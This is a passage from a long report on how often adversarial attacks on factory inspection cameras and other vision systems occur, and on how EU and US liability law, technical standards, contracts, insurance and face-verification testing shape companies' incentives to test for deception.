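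Neither the blur nor the altered video was an adversarial example. Blur tests natural robustness. The altered video replaced the doll with an apple, which would also have deceived a person watching the screen. An attacker would need access to the video feed to make that change. Adversarial training would not help much with either problem. The researchers recommend a mechanism that stops the robot when it cannot see well enough, even if the user tells it to continue.

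### From cars to conveyors

Outsiders can practise attacks on a borrowed or rented car, as Wang and colleagues did with all four of theirs, and any passer-by can reach a road sign. Outsiders cannot rent Magic Eye or easily reach its conveyor, though they could buy an inspection camera that a supplier sells to many plants.

The results on memory apply fairly well to Magic Eye. An attacker has to fool it on every circuit to hide a bolt, but only once to cause a false alarm.

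A casting that passes an inspection camera once is not checked again, so the relevant figure is the average success rate per image. If a misleading surface finish worked as often on castings as the hiding attacks did on single images against unfamiliar models, about 39 of every 100 flawed castings would pass. But those attacks used patterns designed for stop signs, so the rate for castings could be much higher or lower. A plant could protect itself by photographing each part from several angles and rejecting it if any picture shows a defect, though it would also reject more sound parts.

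Tesla's main defence is that an attentive driver can intervene. That defence is weaker in a plant, because a driver can see the real road sign or the oncoming lane, whereas Magic Eye's operator checks only what triggers an alert.

Plants would probably also have the same problem that Mobileye's customers had with older cameras. Factory equipment often stays in service for many years, and if a supplier fixes a weakness only in its next model, the cameras already installed still have it.

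### Eight supposedly real cases

Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit. They left out any case without another detailed source, and any that relied entirely on human effort, such as the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They then added well-known papers whose attacks were supposed to be practical.

| Case | What happened | Main reasons for discounting it |
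|---|---|---|
| Antivirus product | Certain text made malicious files look safe | Outsiders reported it and the company acted |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Academic test; copying the full service would be pointless |
| Face-recognition company | A configuration error exposed its code and training data | Outsiders reported it and the company acted |
| Patterned hat | Researchers hid the wearer from face recognition | Academic test; the pattern attracts attention; easier methods exist |
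| Spam filter | Outsiders built a copy and used it to evade the original | Outsiders reported it; other layers still worked |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to obtain $77 million | Other identity checks could have prevented most of it |
| Search engine | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | None, but Microsoft denied it |
| Voice check | A sound made a system accept the wrong speaker | Academic test; impractical conditions; other checks available |

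The review uses six grounds for discounting a case:

- The attacker had an easier way to achieve the same goal.
- The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.
- The defender could have prevented most such attacks with measures outside machine learning.
- Researchers used only curated data and did not consider a complete system.
- Researchers attacked a realistic or live system, but without malice.
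- Outsiders reported the weakness to the victim, who dealt with it, and no criminal is known to have used it.

An incident in which the only "attackers" were researchers involved no malicious attack, but the tax fraud was real even if other identity checks could have stopped it. The review therefore supports the claim that robust models would seldom have been the best remedy more strongly than the claim that deception is rare. The tax fraud may not even count as an adversarial example, since a good deepfake might also fool a person.

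The way the eight cases were selected also makes them unsuitable for estimating how often attacks occur. Requiring a second detailed source removes incidents that companies kept quiet, and excluding purely human efforts removes many simple tricks. Including academic papers, by contrast, inflates the list with attacks that nobody carried out for gain. The filter was not entirely consistent, because the search-engine case stayed in even though the review says it required no machine learning.

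Public databases have similar limits. The AI Incident Database lists Tencent's tests on Tesla as *Incident 159*, but the editors downgraded the entry to an "issue" because it did not meet their criteria for an incident. If an engineer published evidence that a sticker could hide a worn bolt from a factory camera, the database might treat it the same way, and a count of incidents would then omit a publicly known weakness.

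### Attacks that practitioners reported

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* asked 139 practitioners in an anonymous survey whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, and eight of them said it had happened more than four times. The survey then asked for a short description.

| Description | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Attack on a machine-learning model | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
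| Other security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Three of the five attacks on models involved altered or misleading inputs. In one, job seekers tried different applications to learn what a recruitment system favoured. The other two were errors by the image-recognition systems of autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without these two, only three of 139 respondents, or about 2%, described an attack on a model.

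The remaining two cases involved corrupted training data. One respondent reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled data for the system, felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. Factory inspectors asked to label photographs for a system that will replace them would have a similar motive to mislabel some, and they would need no technical knowledge to do it.

The survey does not give a reliable rate for industry as a whole. The largest groups of respondents worked in healthcare and IT security, and people who had never encountered an attack may have been less inclined to take part. At least nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or the subject was irrelevant to them, and another declined because of confidentiality.

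Apruzzese and colleagues would also expect simple tricks, given their work on real attackers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients, even though people from industry took part in the research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise describes blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the model nor any queries, as the practical option against software that detects intruders on computer networks. As with Magic Eye, outsiders do not normally see this software's output.

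This is evidence about how attackers work and not about how many there are.

### Rare, unnoticed or unreported?

Few attacks are on record, and the simplest explanation is that they are rare. Raff and colleagues attribute the lack of observed attacks mainly to the difficulty of getting full access to a model, and an attacker with that access can usually do harm more easily in other ways. In 2020, Steve Povolny, the head of threat research at McAfee, thought it "quite improbable" that criminals would use such attacks on cars before truly autonomous vehicles existed. His judgement is more credible because his team had just shown that the attack worked and would have gained publicity from making it sound dangerous.

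Attacks may also happen without anyone noticing. Most practitioners do not monitor their models for attacks, and a successful one may look like an ordinary error. The two survey respondents with vehicle errors could not tell whether an attacker had caused them. Tesla's statement that it had never seen an affected customer does not rule out attacks either, because a driver whose car behaved oddly would probably not suspect that a sticker had caused it.

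Victims may instead notice an attack but keep quiet. A carmaker probably wouldn't want to announce that a supplier had got flawed castings past its cameras. The nine respondents who gave no usable details may have had little to report or not been free to report it. Manufacturers' agreements with researchers can also keep details from being published, as with the anonymous car in the traffic-sign study.

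The best explanation probably depends on the type of attack. For carefully computed attacks, the most convincing explanation is that they are rare. Companies that filter spam or detect intruders face attackers every day and employ people to study them, so they had a good chance of noticing such attacks. Industry researchers also took part in the work of Apruzzese and colleagues, which makes it less likely that companies knew of many cases and kept them secret.

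For low-cost tricks against factory cameras, the lack of records is much weaker evidence that attacks are rare. A plant may have nobody looking for them, and a misleading surface finish would pass for normal manufacturing variation. Records would be almost as likely to be missing if these attacks were common as if they were rare.

### Evidence that could settle it

A lack of published attacks is weaker evidence that attacks are rare when fewer of them are noticed and reported. Suppose 100 plants go a year without any published attacks on their cameras. If staff would notice every attack and every plant would publish it, the rule of three gives a maximum of about three attacks a year across all 100 plants, at 95% confidence. If staff notice only one attack in ten, the maximum rises to 30. If plants also publish only a fifth of the attacks they notice, it rises to 150, or more than one per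 plant, so the lack of published attacks is almost no evidence that attacks are rare.

A plant could measure what share of attacks its staff notice by staging some. Suppose an engineer places misleading stickers beside 20 known defects without telling the maintenance team, and keeps a list so that someone can repair the defects in time. If the team finds two of the stickers, its detection rate is about 10%, but with only 20 stickers the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

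Old photographs could reveal attacks that staff missed. When a part fails after passing camera inspection, the plant can check the stored photographs for anything attached to the part, or for a finish that appears on an unusual share of the missed defects from one supplier. If plants examined several hundred such failures and found nothing suspicious, that would be good evidence that attacks are rare. Finding a few attacks would show that they go unnoticed. Plants would have to keep their photographs until parts fail, and at 450,000 per circuit, that would mean storing a great deal or choosing carefully what to keep.

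Finding out whether companies keep attacks quiet would require comparing public records with confidential ones. Insurers, accident investigators and firms that help companies after break-ins all see incidents that never reach a public database. If their files contained many attacks on cameras, the main problem would be reporting. Attacks could still be going unnoticed if the files contained almost none, because companies cannot report attacks they have not discovered.

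## Laws, standards and contracts that decide who pays for a deceived system

A company that uses the break-even formula will usually count only the harm it expects to pay for. Losses from deceived models often fall on somebody else, or nobody can trace them to the model, so companies invest less in defences than the total harm would justify. This is one explanation for why defences are scarce.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspection model is 99% accurate, one part in a million is under attack, an ordinary error costs €100, and an attacked error does €1 million of harm. If the plant paid for all of that harm, it could switch to a robust model that was up to 0.98 percentage points less accurate without losing money. If it paid for a tenth, the limit would be 0.1 points. A robust model that lost half a point would then reduce total losses but increase the plant's own. One that lost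 3.5 points, the smallest average in Bunzel's comparison, would not be worth buying in either case. Shifting costs onto others can therefore explain some decisions against robust models, but not all of them.

Gaps in liability law also cannot explain why a plant lacks protection against its own scrap and downtime. If someone hides a worn bolt from Magic Eye and the conveyor stops, Škoda loses the production, so it already has a financial reason to prevent the attack. But a company will act on that reason only if its staff believe the attack could happen, and many of the practitioners interviewed did not.

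### Harm to people under the new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, contains Europe's main rules on harm to people. It gives a person injured by a defective product a claim against the manufacturer, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

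Under the Directive, people can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for pure economic loss, such as income lost when a business stops. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, so a plant that scraps good castings because someone deceived its camera cannot use the Directive to recover the loss.

Under the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make it defective. The text does not mention adversarial examples, but a court could treat them as such a vulnerability because the EU's AI Act lists them under cybersecurity.

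A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party, such as an attacker, exploited the defect. The claimant must still prove that the defect existed, and one successful sticker attack may not be enough, because the public is perhaps not entitled to expect a camera to withstand every possible sticker.

Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

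Member states must bring their laws into line with the new directive by 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), issued in May, applies the new rules to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

EU countries have been uneven in adopting the new product liability rules. Three countries, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania, had adopted their laws when the law firm tracker *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) was updated in August 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky,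 2026). The Directive does not apply directly, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on that country's old law for a while.

### Which factory systems the AI Act covers

Of these laws, only the AI Act names adversarial examples in its articles, in Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) distinguishes the duty in paragraph 4 to address errors and faults from the duty in paragraph 5 to take measures against poisoning and adversarial attacks. This matches the distinction between natural and adversarial robustness. Providers must take the measures in paragraph 5 "where appropriate", and the Article sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack.

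It is also unclear which attackers the Article covers. Paragraph 5 refers to attempts by unauthorised third parties, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the Article as also covering interference by users. If it does not cover users, a provider might not have to consider a dishonest employee who is authorised to use the system.

Most factory cameras probably fall outside Article 15, which applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a listed use, such as serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

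The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the second group in July 2026. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of quality control are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that checks castings for cosmetic flaws | No | Quality control unrelated to safety |
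| Camera that checks brake parts for cracks | Probably not | A miss could hurt someone, but the camera is not a component of the brake |
| Magic Eye | Probably not | It mainly protects production, though a broken beam overhead could hurt workers |
| Camera that halts a robot arm near a hand | Probably, through machinery law | It performs a safety function |
| Failure forecasts for a power grid | Only if the forecasts perform a safety function or their failure would endanger people or property | Electricity supply is a listed use |

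The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. This could discourage improvements, because a supplier that retrained a model to resist attacks might then have to meet all the high-risk rules. The Omnibus does not settle whether such retraining counts as a significant change.

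Product liability is therefore likely to matter more than the AI Act for a company that sells ordinary inspection software. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, reaches the same conclusion for small Austrian firms that build software.

### Machinery, connected products and a withdrawn directive

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including those of Article 15, to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* fairly describes the plan as relocating the protection rather than dropping it, but the Commission still has to write the requirements.

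Makers of robot arms will have a related duty sooner, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. Its safety annex requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Placing a sticker that stops a camera from recognising a hand seems to count as such an attempt, even though nobody has broken into a computer.

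The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software sold for use with a data connection, so it covers a networked inspection camera. It probably does not cover Magic Eye, because Škoda built it for its own use and does not sell it. The Act's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* requires manufacturers to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in the technical documentation and to deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product.

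The Omnibus linked the Cyber Resilience Act to the AI Act. Under certain conditions, a high-risk system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This saves companies from doing the same work twice. It could also let a supplier pass with an assessment of passwords and updates if the assessor gives little attention to the model.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In some fault-based claims, it would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. Businesses could have used the rules as well as individuals, so a plant suing a model supplier outside their contract might have benefited. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for liability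 rules again in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

| EU law | Relevance to deceived models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive of 2024 | People injured by defective software can claim without proving fault | National laws due on 9 December |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against adversarial examples in high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
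| Machinery Regulation | Safety controls must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Risk assessment and handling of vulnerabilities | Reporting duties since September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Liability Directive | Easier proof of fault and cause | Withdrawn in 2025 |

### A broken handlebar stem

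Suppose a foundry sells cast handlebar stems to a bicycle plant, and some are cracked. The foundry has noticed that cracked stems with one surface finish get past the plant's inspection station, although a person would see the cracks. A system integrator built the station, using a model from a small software company. In 2027, a stem snaps and the rider breaks a wrist, at a cost of €60,000. Under the new Directive, the rider could consider claims against the foundry, the bicycle manufacturer, the integrator and the software company.

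| Defendant | Basis of the claim | Best defence | Does the model's robustness matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle plant | It made a bicycle with a defective part | Hardly any | No |
| Foundry | It made the defective stem | Hardly any | No |
| System integrator | Its station let a dangerous part through | No inspection catches everything | Yes |
| Model supplier | Its software made the station defective | The integrator's design or instructions caused the failure | Yes |

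The rider can sue the plant without knowing that it has a camera. A stem that snaps in normal riding is an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes a defect. In many countries, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence does not help the plant, because anyone who looked at the stem could have discovered the crack. The foundry's deceit does not reduce what the plant owes the rider either.

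The plant would owe the same amount whether its model was robust or fragile, or if the plant had no inspection at all. Much the same rule has applied to bicycle makers since the 1985 directive. The second step of the incentive argument is therefore weak for plants that make consumer goods, because they are already legally liable for injuries.

Liability for injuries gives the plant little reason to buy a robust model in particular. A rider hurt by a crack that the camera missed because of glare has the same claim as one hurt by a crack that the foundry disguised. Liability therefore raises the cost of ordinary misses and attacked misses together, but how much ordinary accuracy is worth trading for robustness depends on the ratio between those costs. A robust model that misses more ordinary cracks could even lead to more injuries. Liability does give the plant a reason to adopt measures that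 catch more cracks of every kind, such as a second camera angle or a manual check of a sample.

The model's robustness matters legally only in the claims against the integrator and the model supplier. The inspection station is not part of the bicycle, so the rider would have to argue that the station is itself defective and that the defect caused the injury. In the rider's favor, the court takes into account a product's failure to prevent damage if that is its purpose, as with a smoke alarm. The integrator could reply that it sold the station to reduce scrap and warranty claims, not to protect riders. No court has yet decided such a case under the new Directive, and the rider doesn't need to bring one if the plant can pay.

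After compensating the rider, the plant would try to recover its money. Suppose it also recalls 3,000 bicycles at €50 each, which adds €150,000 that the Directive does not cover. The foundry ought to pay for everything but has gone bankrupt. If the integrator is also liable, it might have to reimburse the €60,000, but its contract excludes recall costs. The integrator has in turn agreed not to seek money from the software company. The Directive expressly allows such waivers for small software makers, although Freeman and colleagues note that the German and Slovak drafts left the provision out. (The German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allows such agreements.)

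The plant then pays €150,000, the integrator pays €60,000, and the software company pays nothing, although it is the only one that can retrain the model. The rider could still sue the software company, because a waiver between companies does not bind an injured person. In practice, though, the incentive argument applies better to companies that supply models for inspection stations than to plants.

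Liability is different for a robot arm. If a sticker prevents the arm's camera from recognising a worker's hand and the arm injures the worker, the arm has failed to provide the expected safety. The worker then has a straightforward claim against the arm's maker and possibly against the model supplier, while accident insurance schemes often protect the employer from being sued. Because the companies most likely to pay can also improve the model, makers of camera-guided safety systems have a stronger reason to test for deception than makers of inspection stations.

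### The same injury in the United States

An American rider would also have a strong claim against the bicycle plant. In most states, a seller is liable for a product that departs from its intended design, as a cracked stem does, no matter how careful the seller was.

The claim against the model supplier would be harder, partly because American courts have not settled whether software on its own is a product. If it is, the rider would usually have to show that the design was defective. In many states, this requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and an adversarially trained model is an obvious candidate. The supplier could cite the laboratory results on clean accuracy and argue that the robust model might not have been safer if it missed more ordinary cracks.

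The rider could also claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand's well-known test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If regular attack tests cost $20,000 a year and could prevent a $5 million accident, omitting them would be negligent when the yearly chance of that accident was above 1 in 250. Hand's test has the same weakness as the cost model, since nobody has a good estimate of how often such attacks occur.

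Evidence that hardly anyone in its industry runs adversarial tests would help a supplier's defense, but it would not decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most operators did not provide radios either, but Hand wrote that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. The comparison with adversarial testing is imperfect, because radios were cheap and storms were common.

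The foundry's deceit could matter more than in Europe, because a third party's deliberate crime can relieve a defendant of liability if the defendant had no reason to foresee it. A supplier of casting inspection systems might successfully argue that deception was unforeseeable, though a supplier of face-recognition locks could hardly do so. Each published attack on an inspection system would weaken that defence.

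American tort law generally leaves purely commercial losses to contracts, so the plant bears the cost of scrap and downtime. A weakness that nobody has exploited is also hard to sue over. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners sued because their cars were open to hacking, and a federal court in California dismissed the case in 2015, mainly because the risk of a future attack was too speculative. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017. A plant that discovers a fragile model before anyone has attacked it will probably have to rely on its warranty.

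### Standards without a pass mark

Courts and buyers often use technical standards to decide what counts as reasonable. A standard can require a company to consider attacks, or it can set a pass mark for the system. At the bicycle plant, the station might have to reject at least 95% of 200 cracked stems when a tester with full access to the model chooses the finish. The general standards for industrial AI contain no such pass mark.

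| Standard | Subject | What it contributes | Minimum accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Threat modelling, security testing, and protection matched to the attacker | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Methods for defining and checking robustness | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | A process for setting safety requirements and gathering evidence | None |
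| ETSI EN 304 223 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Thirteen principles over five phases of a system's life | None |

IEC 62443 is the series of standards that plants are most likely to know. It gives separate duties to the plant, the integrator and the product supplier, which is useful when each company expects another to do the testing. Its four security levels, which are unrelated to safety integrity levels, describe attackers ranging from someone who causes a breach by accident to a well-funded and highly motivated group. The requirements mainly concern access, networks and software. One requires control systems to check their inputs for valid form and content, but a photograph of a stem with a misleading finish is still valid input.

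The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to the subject. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, the mathematical proofs behind many certified defences. Engineers still have to choose the perturbation budget themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in cars but not in the factories that build them, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity. The ETSI standard, which *Auto-ART* describes as the first globally applicable European standard for AI cybersecurity, is a general baseline.

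*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, puts adversarial examples in the same risk area as distorted images and sensor noise. Developers have to define the range of inputs the system should handle, then show that it processes them without error "as far as possible". Two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model that withstands 70% of attacks meets that requirement.

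The European standards for the AI Act could be more specific than the Act itself. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and a company that follows the finished versions will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards will therefore largely determine what "appropriate" means in Article 15. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that work on them was continuing despite the postponement. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that standards for assessing robustness should account for the context in which a system operates.

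That would rule out a single pass mark for all AI systems, and for good reason. Testing with the usual budget of 8 brightness levels per pixel would not show how the bicycle plant's system handles surface finishes. A fixed test would also encourage suppliers to prepare for that test alone, and plants that no one has a reason to deceive would have to pay for it. But a company can satisfy a duty to consider attacks by writing that it considers them unlikely. This will often be correct, but someone reading the document could not easily tell when it is wrong. Separate pass marks for particular products, like those for face-recognition systems presented with masks and photographs, avoid some of these problems.

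### Warranties, caps and insurance

If the law leaves a loss with the plant, a contract can move it to the supplier. In a typical warranty, the supplier promises that the system will meet its specification. Suppose the bicycle plant's station has to reject 98 of 100 defective sample stems at handover. It passes, and a year later the foundry finds a finish that misleads it. The samples did not include that finish, so the integrator has kept its promise.

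A more useful clause would describe the attacker, as a threat model does. For instance, the integrator could agree to test cracked stems in every finish a foundry could plausibly supply, report the results for each finish, and repeat the test after every retraining. The plant could also learn something from the price of this clause, since an integrator that has never run such a test will probably quote a high price or refuse.

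Contracts between companies usually cap the supplier's liability, often at the price of the system. If an €80,000 inspection station causes a €2 million stoppage, a cap at the purchase price leaves the plant with 96% of the loss. These contracts usually exclude lost production as well. Courts mostly accept such terms, but national laws set some limits. German law does not allow a company to exclude liability in advance for its own deliberate wrongdoing, and American commercial law lets companies exclude indirect losses unless the exclusion is grossly unfair. Under the new Directive, companies cannot limit what they owe to an injured person, but they can divide that amount among themselves.

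The AI Act requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply. This could solve the problem of the sealed model file, but machinery is now outside that part of the Act, and the Commission does not have to carry the rule over into machinery law. Unless it does, robot makers will have to negotiate access themselves.

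It is unclear which insurance policy, if any, covers losses caused by a deceived camera. Cyber policies usually cover intrusions and data loss and often exclude bodily injury. Liability and property policies may exclude losses from cyberattacks. One common clause in the London market defines a cyber act as a malicious act that involves access to a computer system, or its use or operation. A surface finish that misleads a camera involves no access, but an insurer could argue that it interferes with the system's operation. The loss might then fall outside both the cyber policy and the liability or property policy.

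Some newer insurance exclusions name AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These would not normally affect a model that only classifies castings, though some insurers have written broader ones. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warns that the new liability law may leave businesses with insurance gaps. Its publisher has an interest in policy reviews, but a review is sensible for a software company that has never thought of itself as a manufacturer.

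Insurers could also encourage testing by charging less for systems that pass. To set the discount, they would need to know how much the tests reduce claims, but there are hardly any claims to study.

### Could a test report be used against the company?

Some companies may avoid testing because a test creates a record of known flaws that can be used against them in court. Suppose the integrator discovers that its station misses 12 of 40 cracked stems with a certain finish, and does nothing. If the rider later sues, a court can order the integrator to hand over the test report, which would help to prove the defect. In the United States, the report could also show that the integrator knew of the danger and ignored it, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

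Courts may order a company to prepare documents from information it already has. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law expressly allows this, while Finland limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented. Some companies commission tests through their lawyers, hoping to keep the results confidential. This can protect the lawyers' advice, but not the underlying facts.

However, not testing is a poor defence. Under the Directive, liability does not depend on what the company knew. The exception for undiscoverable defects depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and researchers have published adversarial examples since 2013. In a negligence case, a court considers what a reasonable company would have found out, so a supplier is at fault for not trying a few finishes if a competent supplier would have tried them.

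If a court presumes a defect because the technology is complex, a company without test results also has little evidence to rebut the presumption. A competitor that had tested 200 cracked stems in ten finishes could at least try to do so. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of the products it covers to document their risk assessment, so they will not be able to avoid creating a record.

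European and American law both protect companies that fix the flaws they find. In Europe, releasing a better version of a product does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. Neither rule protects a company that finds a flaw and keeps selling the product without fixing it.

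A company therefore has the most reason to fear a record of its test results if it doesn't intend to act on them. Other companies can reduce the risk by deciding before the test which results will lead to a repair and setting aside money for it. If 12 of 40 cracked stems get through in the first test, and only one gets through in a repeat test after the integrator adds a second camera angle, the two reports together are easier to defend in court than the first report alone or no report at all.

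## Sectors where testing against deception is routine

Suppliers of face-verification software and antivirus products routinely have people try to fool their models, but suppliers of inspection cameras rarely do. Comparing these markets helps to evaluate explanations for why factory systems are seldom tested this way.

### Photos, masks and replayed videos

Face-verification software compares a new picture of a person with a stored one, such as a passport photo. Phones use it to unlock, banks to open accounts remotely, and border gates to check travellers. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a printed photo, a mask or a replayed video to defeat the check. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) quotes the international definition, which covers anything presented "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy", so it also includes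 a banned gambler who wears a disguise to enter a casino.

Suppliers add software that judges whether the camera is looking at a live person, and the standard for testing it is ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to ISO/IEC (2023), the standard covers test methods, the reporting of results and a classification of known attacks. Testers report two main error rates:

attack error rate = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type

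false-alarm rate = genuine users rejected as attacks / all genuine users

Testers calculate the rate of wrongly accepted attacks separately for each type of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 10 of 1,000 printed photos and 8 of 10 masks. It accepts under 2% of attacks overall, but an attacker who knew these results would use a mask.

The standard sets no pass mark. It also has no levels of difficulty, as VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out. The "Level 1" and "Level 2" results that suppliers often advertise use levels from iBeta, a US test laboratory.

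### An attacker with $30 and eight hours

iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) describes its own tests and those of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords.

| Test | Attack types | Attempts | Attacker's resources | Share of attacks that may succeed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | 6 | 900 | $30 of material per type | 0% | 4 to 6 weeks |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5 | 750 | $300 of material per type | 1% | 6 to 8 weeks |
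| FIDO component certificate | 14 | 2,100 | Ordinary and specialised equipment | 15% or 7%, depending on the certificate | 2 to 3 months |

Testers also have limited time. In a 2025 test described in iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter*, they had eight hours for each type of attack. The people they impersonated willingly supplied high-quality photos and videos, which a real attacker might struggle to get.

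The laboratory, not the supplier, chooses the attacks. Banks tell suppliers which test they require, according to iBeta, which profits from that demand. Some demand also comes from government. A draft US guideline on digital identity required attack detection for remote face checks, with fewer than 15% of attacks succeeding. FaceTec, which sells attack-detection software, objected that the draft did not require compliance with ISO/IEC 30107-3.

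Passing these tests does not prove that a system is secure. If none of 900 attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for the overall success rate. But the limit for any one of the six attack types is 2%, because each type is tried only 150 times. All the attempts also involve the same ten people.

For remote identity checks, the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) limits the success rate of attacks to 7% for each type and 4% across all types. The system may allow up to five tries, so an attacker whose method works 7% of the time would get in about 30% of the time if the tries are independent. Suppliers usually aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by bad luck. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists one system, from the British company iProov, that accepted none of the attacks and rejected 0.14% of genuine users.

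FIDO also limits how often a system may reject genuine users, to 5% or 7% depending on the certificate, so a supplier cannot pass by making the software too strict. The buyer sees the loss of ordinary accuracy alongside the protection, which addresses the main objection to robust models in factories.

The requirements have become stricter over time. A draft from January 2018 allowed up to half of the attacks of any one type to succeed, as long as the success rate for most types stayed below 20%. FIDO introduced the 7% limit in 2020 and added deepfake videos in 2023. But the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) still concentrates on attacks that need "minimal expertise".

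iBeta has since added a Level 3 test for banks and governments, which allows longer preparation and uses custom-made realistic masks. Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reported in January 2026 that Yoti, a British identity company, was the first to pass. In March, Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test* reported that Incode was the second, and that its software made no errors on iPhones or Android phones.

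### NIST's test of 82 detectors

NIST ran a larger test in 2023 and kept its pictures secret from the developers. Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. The algorithms received only stored photos and videos, so they could not shine coloured light on the face or prompt the person to blink.

The researchers compared the algorithms at two settings. One fixed false alarms at 1%, since a border gate with few attackers might accept some missed attacks to avoid delaying travellers. The other fixed missed attacks at 1%, since a bank might rather inconvenience customers than miss an attack. The table gives the best result on still photos for each type of impersonation attack.

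| Attack | Attacks missed, with 1% false alarms | False alarms, with 1% of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
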